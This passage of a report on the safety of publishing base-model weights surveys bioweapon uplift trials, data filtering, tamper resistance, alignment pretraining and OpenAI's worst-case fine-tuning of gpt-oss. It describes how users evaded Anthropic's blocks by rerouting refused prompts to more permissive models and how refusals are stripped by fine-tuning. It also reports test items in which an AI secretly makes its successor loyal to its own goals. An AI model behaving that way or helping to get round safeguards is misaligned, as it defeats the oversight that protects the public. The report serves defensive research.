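Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. No difference in the full group was statistically significant. People with models also got further before failing, and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models slightly hindering people, substantially helping them, or anything in between.

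Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show that a novice could carry out the whole process, or that a more skilled person would gain as little. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

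Models helped much more with biology done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. One explanation for the contrast is that people in the laboratory lacked hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text.

A later analysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice also played a part. It drew on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the right pieces of DNA for one task, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56, however, had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and a workable method.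 Among those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% among all 56.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial could find a larger effect. The implications for the public are a matter of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

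The trial is only indirect evidence about base models, because its participants used closed models that follow instructions well. To measure how much risk a base release adds, researchers would have to compare people using the base model with people using an aligned open model with its refusals removed. A novice would probably find the base model harder to use.

### How far open models trail

Evidence from closed models becomes relevant to open ones after a delay. The Irish Times reports that open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed models within six to twelve months. On that pattern, open models would have been close to the models used in the trial by mid-2026. In 2027 they would approach the 2026 models that give better laboratory advice, so the reassuring result from mid-2025 may not apply for long.

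The lag varies by task, so a single figure for it leaves out important differences. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but does better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This self-reported result on a harmless task shows little about how Kimi K3 would perform in a cyberattack or a laboratory. A lag measured on aligned models also doesn't apply directly to base models, which lack the later training.

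The delay gives defenders some time. While closed models are ahead, software companies can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability from a model that nobody supervises. This works only if defenders have access, and the closed models' guardrails blocked Hugging Face's investigators when they tried to analyse the July attack. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' and that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. They urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

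### What account monitoring catches

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives recent examples of what a provider can catch when it runs a model on its own machines. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes the report's five biological cases. In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. In another case, a researcher planning bird flu work exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, while Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher away from its more capable models.

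Anthropic banned the accounts, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. If the same people had run an open-weight model themselves, its developer could not have done any of this.

The cases do not show that monitoring prevented an attack. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity but could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm. The people in the five cases were working scientists. Anthropic also said the cases could not demonstrate that anyone would use the models' abilities to develop a real weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A provider's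 count also leaves out any misuse it did not notice.

Determined users also found ways around the controls. The chikungunya request had come through an intermediary platform that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and, when Claude rejected a prompt, sent it to models with more permissive safeguards. Singh writes that the operator regained access with new identities after the ban. Monitoring makes a closed model harder to misuse, but how much harder depends on how easily the user can switch to another model.

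Publishing a base model's weights greatly reduces monitoring if the aligned model is available only through the developer's API, because the base weights then offer the first unmonitored access to a model of that ability. It makes little difference if the aligned model's weights are already public, since the developer already can't monitor most of that model's use. Some oversight may still be possible when people run open models on rented services. Kapoor and colleagues point out that dedicated model hosts know which models they are running, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them.

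### Harms that need no expertise

The difficulty of laboratory work and the lag of open models behind closed ones offer little protection against abuse, fraud and propaganda, where the text itself causes much of the harm. In tests reported by The Irish Times, a version of Google's Gemma 3 without its safeguards wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Small models can be enough to cause such harms. Wang and colleagues found similar average risk scores for Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on questions about subjects including hate speech and fraud. Withholding only the largest base models would therefore do little to prevent these harms.

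One more base model probably adds little to the risk of abusive text, since anyone who wants to produce it can already choose from thousands of altered models. But each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a long series of releases can make abuse much easier even if each one adds almost no marginal risk.

A base model could produce more varied text than an aligned one. West and Potts found its output less predictable than that of aligned models built on it, which might help someone who wants a thousand fake reviews that do not sound alike. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested this use. Defenders can still act where the text is posted. CBS News reports that Anthropic removed three Iranian state-aligned accounts that had used Claude for influence operations, in part to make posts seem to come from independent news sources. If the operators had used an open model,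 the social networks that carried the posts could still have removed those posts.

People can also cause harm unintentionally. A company might put a base model behind a public chat page without aligning it, and a customer might then receive abuse or dangerous advice. The cost comparison does not cover this case because it considers only people who are trying to cause harm. In this case, the base model can be riskier than its aligned version even if it gives a malicious user no advantage. Kapoor and colleagues found no settled norms for dividing responsibility for safety between the developer of an open model and those who build on it. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others.

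## Safeguards built in during pretraining

A base model lacks the trained refusals and external filters of a commercial chatbot, so any safeguard in its published weights has to come from what the model did or did not learn from its training text. Developers can remove some of that text, add to it, or change the training procedure so that the model is slow to learn an unwanted subject later.

Developers have had little success removing knowledge from a model after pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Unlearning methods, which try to erase a subject from a finished model, tend to fail after a little further training. A safeguard built in during pretraining also carries over to the aligned model, which starts from the base weights. It therefore makes both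 models harder to misuse, but it has no effect on other developers' unfiltered models.

### Leaving a subject out

The most direct safeguard is to remove text that teaches dangerous subjects from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* at a larger scale than earlier open research had.

The researchers first had to choose what the model should not know, and they settled on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, such as which modified viruses carry genes into cells most efficiently. A public benchmark of multiple-choice questions, WMDP-Bio, already tested this knowledge. A developer filtering training data for a commercial model would have to decide for itself what to remove, and a passage on virus genetics may be as useful to a vaccine laboratory as to an attacker.

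The researchers then had to find such text in a very large collection. Running a neural network on every document would take a lot of computation, so they built a two-stage filter. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the whole collection for these terms and let through the documents that contained hardly any, about 92% of the total. The rest went to a small text classifier, which the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell ordinary biology from the target subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

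Measuring a filter's effect requires training a model on the filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained the baseline model on the unfiltered collection. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document the keywords caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. For another model, they used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models had the same amount of training.

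Finally, the researchers tested whether the filtered models lacked the targeted knowledge and whether they had lost anything else. They first had to fix the benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version and showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

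### How long the effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, but filtering lasted much longer under further training. Earlier safeguards like circuit breaking had failed within several hundred steps of training on harmful text, often far fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training, using about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered-out subject, which was the most the test covered. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it soon undid circuit breaking. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

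O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the pretraining text, is not much. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and text on truly dangerous methods may be even harder to assemble. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing. The filter therefore protects mainly against people who lack the data or the skill to use it.

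A filtered model can still use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and included in each prompt the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models and the baseline both did well. A model connected to a search tool could find such text itself, although the researchers point out that the user could have read the same page without the model. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood every attack in the study. Since circuit breaking does not turn a model into an assistant, a developer could apply it to base weights before publishing them.

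These results come from models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and the questions tested a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A determined attacker might also find a better method than the researchers did.

### Finer filters and larger models

A filter that judges whole documents must either discard a useful article because of one unwanted paragraph or keep both. Models can learn from even short passages. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, acquired some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

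Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to try to prevent models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the method, the model could still read those tokens, but training ignored its predictions of them. The other version also ignored those predictions and replaced the tokens in the text with a blank marker.

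The slowdown from filtering is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion weights, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents. Both methods became more effective as models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but not of subjects further from medicine.

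The filtered models also took longer to retrain, but how much longer depended on the filter. To catch up with the unfiltered model, a model trained with token replacement needed 13 times as much medical text as one treated with unlearning, while a model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, using different tests and a different method of comparison.

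Developers who align a filtered base model may still want it to refuse questions on the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse medical questions and answer non-medical ones. Models pretrained with token replacement refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. The model pretrained on filtered documents refused non-medical questions nearly as often as medical ones.

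Other experiments in 2026 support the finding that filtering has more effect in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, those trained on filtered data fell further behind those trained on unfiltered data on the removed capabilities, but stayed close on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models of up to 3 billion weights that predict protein sequences instead of words. However, a modest amount of training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance.

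Evidence is mixed on whether larger filtered models are also harder to retrain. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the retraining needed became a smaller share of pretraining as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite on one of their measures, though their protein models may be a poor guide to language models.

None of these experiments repeats Deep Ignorance at a larger scale. Their largest language model has 5 billion weights, while Ling-3.0-flash-base has 124 billion. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the larger of which has about 120 billion. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, and suggest that results may depend on how filtering is implemented. They could not make precise comparisons because developers often do not disclose how much text they removed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,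 OpenAI reported that gpt-oss did not reach the company's high capability thresholds even after adversarial fine-tuning. That result concerns the model's overall capability, so it does not show how much filtering contributed.

### Making unwanted training slow

A model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge of the removed subject but can still learn it later. Tamper-resistant training aims to make the model learn that subject slowly, so that adding the capability requires more resources than a misuser is willing to spend. Most earlier methods started from a finished model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) instead builds in the resistance during pretraining, again with medicine as the subject to suppress.

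They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Ordinary training on the rest lowers the loss ℓ, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed medical documents. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(remaining text)

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text)

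where θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and c sets the strength of the suppression. The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the averages in millions of tokens.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
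|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, about 20 times as much training was needed with suppression as with document filtering alone. The suppressed model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered model. Its performance fell more on biology questions, and much more on medical ones.

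The numbers in the table are not comparable to the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predict medical articles, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether larger models could answer questions about a narrower subject. The choice of measure also matters within Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. In the longest fine-tuning runs, the suppressed models lost their lead over the token-filtered ones on medical questions.

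Some developers have begun to use tamper-resistant methods in their releases, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain how well these methods work against real attacks. Their effectiveness is hard to judge partly because researchers have tested different methods against different attacks and scored them differently. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models, including some base models.

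### Which harms filtering can address

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its text. Toxic language does not depend on rare facts. A model can combine ordinary words into abuse, and it can write a scam email with little beyond what it learns from normal business correspondence. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can durably suppress knowledge but not general tendencies like these.

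Two earlier teams removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data of small models. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. The teams suggested that a model may need some familiarity with harmful behaviour to avoid it.

In their review of 16 open problems, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering pretraining data seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for some narrower topics. This may be because a model can infer part of a narrow topic from related text that the filter keeps.

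Programming presents a different problem because engineers need to understand software flaws to repair them, and attackers can use the same knowledge to exploit them. Removing everything useful for an attack would remove much of the model's value. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive security work.

Roland and colleagues made some progress on this with a method that also covers cybersecurity and specialised code. They added modules to the network and updated them selectively during pretraining, so that each module stored the knowledge of one field. Disabling a module removed that field's capabilities and left the others largely intact, with results close to those of filtering. A developer could delete a module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted customers. This suggests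 that some specialised security knowledge can be separated from a model's other capabilities. It is harder to say whether a model with strong general programming skills can be kept from finding software flaws.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Filtering pretraining data has been less successful at shaping a model's conduct than at limiting its knowledge, and adding text may work better for conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) studies how a base model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. The model predicts what such an assistant would do, and its training data includes many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. The paper examines whether adding more text about well-behaved systems would change that prediction.

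The researchers wrote 4,174 test questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, drawing on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one acceptable and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose between making it follow the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had language models write thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, in forms such as news articles, lectures and film plots. The researchers had no documents written for the other 1,503, so that they could test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

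The researchers then compared four base models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
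| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. The drop from 40% to 6% is more informative than the drop from 45% to 9% because the trained model had seen no documents written for those questions. But a single model wrote both sets of questions from similar sources, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

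All four models then went through the same alignment training, with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. When a further prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. However, the training made that model slightly worse than it had been as a base model, and the model trained on bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think a behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has clearly learned it, but they do not have a firm explanation.

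After alignment, models trained with the added documents also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven benchmarks of general ability. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

Developers may not need to add the documents from the start. Tice and colleagues trained the finished unfiltered base model on another billion tokens, half of them from these documents. After alignment, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. An organisation could therefore apply the method to a base model someone else has published. But if a developer adds the documents late and also publishes an earlier checkpoint, users of that checkpoint will not get the benefit.

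The effect may not survive every kind of later training. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, now a common form of later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from related methods that add such documents between pretraining and alignment. In one case the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, but in another it tended to disappear when the developers trained the model to reason.

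Alignment pretraining probably does little to prevent deliberate misuse of base weights. It changes how the model continues text about an AI assistant, but a user who wants a harmful document can prompt the model with the beginning of that document instead. Alignment pretraining is more useful to a developer who wants to build a trustworthy assistant on the base model.

### Open problems for base weights

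Several of the 16 problems that Casper and colleagues list concern the training data and so apply directly to base models. One is how to filter text in many languages. A list of English keywords would miss much of the equivalent material in Latvian, which matters for a model such as Prelude 9B that covers 35 languages.

Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, because they learn more from each example and so could learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well if they set it to remove more text and trained the model with enough computation, but the stricter setting also removes more harmless text. Even a filter with no errors might not be enough, because language models can sometimes infer facts that no single document states. Researchers do not yet know how much dangerous knowledge a model could infer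 from text that a filter has rightly kept.

Mistakes are expensive to correct because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from the beginning. Developers can look for failures earlier by training smaller trial models, but these may not learn enough about the subject for the failure to show.

The public also knows little about the filters developers use. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The later *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about the categories. Beam's developers filtered out sexual and other unsuitable content, removed sensitive personal data and deleted duplicates so that the model would memorise less. They left filters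 tailored to individual harms for future training runs.

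## Testing a model before its weights are published

A developer that has filtered its training data still has to find out what the finished model can do before publication, while it can still withhold the model. Developers usually do this by questioning the aligned version that ordinary users will receive. That suits a closed service, where the company controls what users can alter. When the weights will be published, testers also need to know what the model could do after someone has modified it. If it is a base model, they first have to find a way to get it to answer questions.

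### Why the version as released is a poor guide

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study by OpenAI staff, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. A determined attacker, however, will fine-tune the model first. In the study's tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

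Refusals can prevent a tester from measuring a model's ability. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave several models tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Refusals are easy to remove once a model's weights are published. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a user with dozens of training examples can undo even tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes. A tester who leaves the refusals in place will miss more as models grow, because Dombrowski and colleagues found that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens with size.

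Removing refusals only reveals what the model can already do. Users can also connect it to a web browser, let it try a task many times, train it further in one field or merge it with another model. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess a range of possible variants, and they regard the results of ordinary prompting as only a lower bound on the worst case. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on the research literature, Casper (2025) likewise concluded that attacks on a model's weights or internal activations bring out harmful abilities better than prompts do.

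No developer can test every variant of a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the models people use drift a little further from the one the developer tested with each generation of fine-tuned copies. A developer can instead estimate the strongest version that a particular kind of attacker could build, which means deciding who the attacker is. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. Because people share altered models, the developer has to consider the most capable group likely to publish its work, even if most users could never do that work themselves.

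The developers of Apertus, a fully open multilingual model family, routinely apply part of this approach. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they remove the refusals from a copy of every release candidate, test it, and give outside evaluators access to it. They also review every candidate by hand, and a single risk that is both likely and severe can block the release. Removing refusals takes far fewer resources than training a model to be as dangerous as possible, but it cannot show how much more dangerous that training would make the model.

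Tests of normal behaviour are still useful to companies that host open models. Such a company has no wish to attack the model, so the released version is the right one to test on its behalf. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Zico Kolter, co-founder of the safety startup Gray Swan, who says that a company hosting an open model wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in". Gray Swan publishes a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. In its test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, attackers compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

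### Getting a base model to show what it knows

A base model can fail a test because it continues the question instead of answering it. A test designed for assistants may therefore underestimate the model's knowledge.

A quiz about birds might have 100 questions like this one: "Which bird lays its eggs in other birds' nests? A. Robin. B. Cuckoo. C. Heron. D. Swift." A program marks the quiz by checking for a letter at the start of each response. Suppose the base model has learned 80 of the answers, and a tester asks the questions in three different ways.

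The first method is to enter the question alone. Many quiz sheets list all the questions before any answers, so the model may well continue with another question about birds. If it does, the marking program finds no answer letter and gives no point.

The second is to put a few solved questions before the real one, each ending with "Answer:" and the correct letter. The prompt ends with the real question and "Answer:", so the most likely next token is a letter. The solved questions make it clear what kind of document the model is continuing, without changing its weights.

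The third method is light instruction training. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few hundred multiple-choice questions about cooking and geography, with their answers, then enters the question about the cuckoo on its own. The fine-tuning teaches the copy to answer with a letter without teaching it anything about birds.

Let k be the share of answers the model knows and f the share of questions to which it responds with a readable letter. If it guesses among the four options whenever it does not know, and is as likely to give a letter either way, its expected score is

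f × [k + (1 − k)/4]

With k at 80%, the part in square brackets is 85%. The values of f below are invented for illustration.

| Way of asking | Readable answers (f) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 30% | 26% |
| Three solved questions first | 90% | 77% |
| Light instruction training | 98% | 83% |

The score for the bare questions is almost what a model would get by guessing. A tester who saw only that score would conclude that the model knew nothing about birds and, if the subject were dangerous, might approve the release for that reason. Recording the fraction of readable responses, f, would reveal the mistake, because dividing the score by f gives 85% in all three cases. Testers can also ignore the format and compare the probabilities the model gives to each complete answer.

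Light training needs a control, because practice questions about birds might raise the score by teaching the model new facts. Using practice questions on unrelated subjects reduces that risk, and so does giving the same training to a model known to lack knowledge of the subject. If that model's score stays near 25%, the training has mostly taught the format.

A misuser needs only a text editor to add solved examples to a prompt. Wang and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2 base models by including examples in the prompt. A developer that reports only the score on questions asked without examples has therefore tested the base model in a way that few serious users would use it.

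Long tasks are also harder to test than quiz questions, because the model has to plan, use tools, notice errors and keep going, and a base model may have had little training in any of these. A few hundred examples may not be enough to bring out these skills, so a poor result on a long task after light training is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than a poor result on a quiz. A careful test would go on to train the model much further, as a well-funded attacker might.

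### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025, starting from an almost finished aligned model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with good engineers, data on the harmful subject and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

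OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests. OpenAI then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on computer security, with a terminal and a browser. It did not publish the altered weights.

The team judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most an attacker might get from the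 closed model by tricking it. This is a generous estimate of what o3 offered attackers, because the public could use only the version that refused.

The four main biology tests gave these results for the biology-trained gpt-oss.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that papers often leave out, as multiple-choice questions | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
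| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using procedures that are not online | Worse | Better than all three |

The model was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. The one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter much, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on tacit knowledge. On four other tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the altered versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with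 a browser.

The computer security training achieved less. The tests included puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. Training on 264 easier puzzles raised the score on professional ones slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, no model succeeded without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed because of poor general habits, such as misjudging how long a tool would run or abandoning a promising approach.

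An attacker might let the model try again after it fails. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Somebody using their own machines to search public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

The study also compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini to see whether filtering had worked. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology, which suggests that this partial filter had little effect, although the models also differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining on the filtered documents might raise the model's abilities more than reinforcement learning did,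 but they did not test this. The question matters particularly for base releases, because someone with base weights would be well placed to try it.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models without giving them the same malicious training, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Giving them that training would probably make gpt-oss look less exceptional. The training dataset was also fairly small, and more elaborate software for managing the model's work might have produced better results, which would raise the estimate of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss itself.

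OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or computer security. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model, as released, came close to the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publication might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

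### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release. It made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. Some of the recommendations changed the study. For example, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores, then tested all the models again. ProtocolQA was especially important because o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time.

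METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. It would similarly help testers of base models to count unreadable answers separately, since these may not reflect a lack of ability either.

OpenAI set narrow limits on METR's review. It would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR to judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or to consider the possibility that a better-resourced company might retrain the model for legitimate biology and publish the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

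METR and OpenAI disagreed mainly over how to define High capability. METR wanted clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores and the verdict but cannot check how one led to the other.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often give outside evaluators limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Once the weights are public, anyone can examine them for as long as they like, but by then the results can no longer affect the decision to publish.

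### How many developers run such tests

OpenAI's study is far from typical. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that existing practices, designed largely for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights, and it proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4). Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

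The review counts model families, and one family can contain base and aligned models of several sizes, so the totals do not show how often developers tested a base checkpoint separately. A developer might satisfy a requirement by testing only its aligned model, then publish the untested base weights alongside it.

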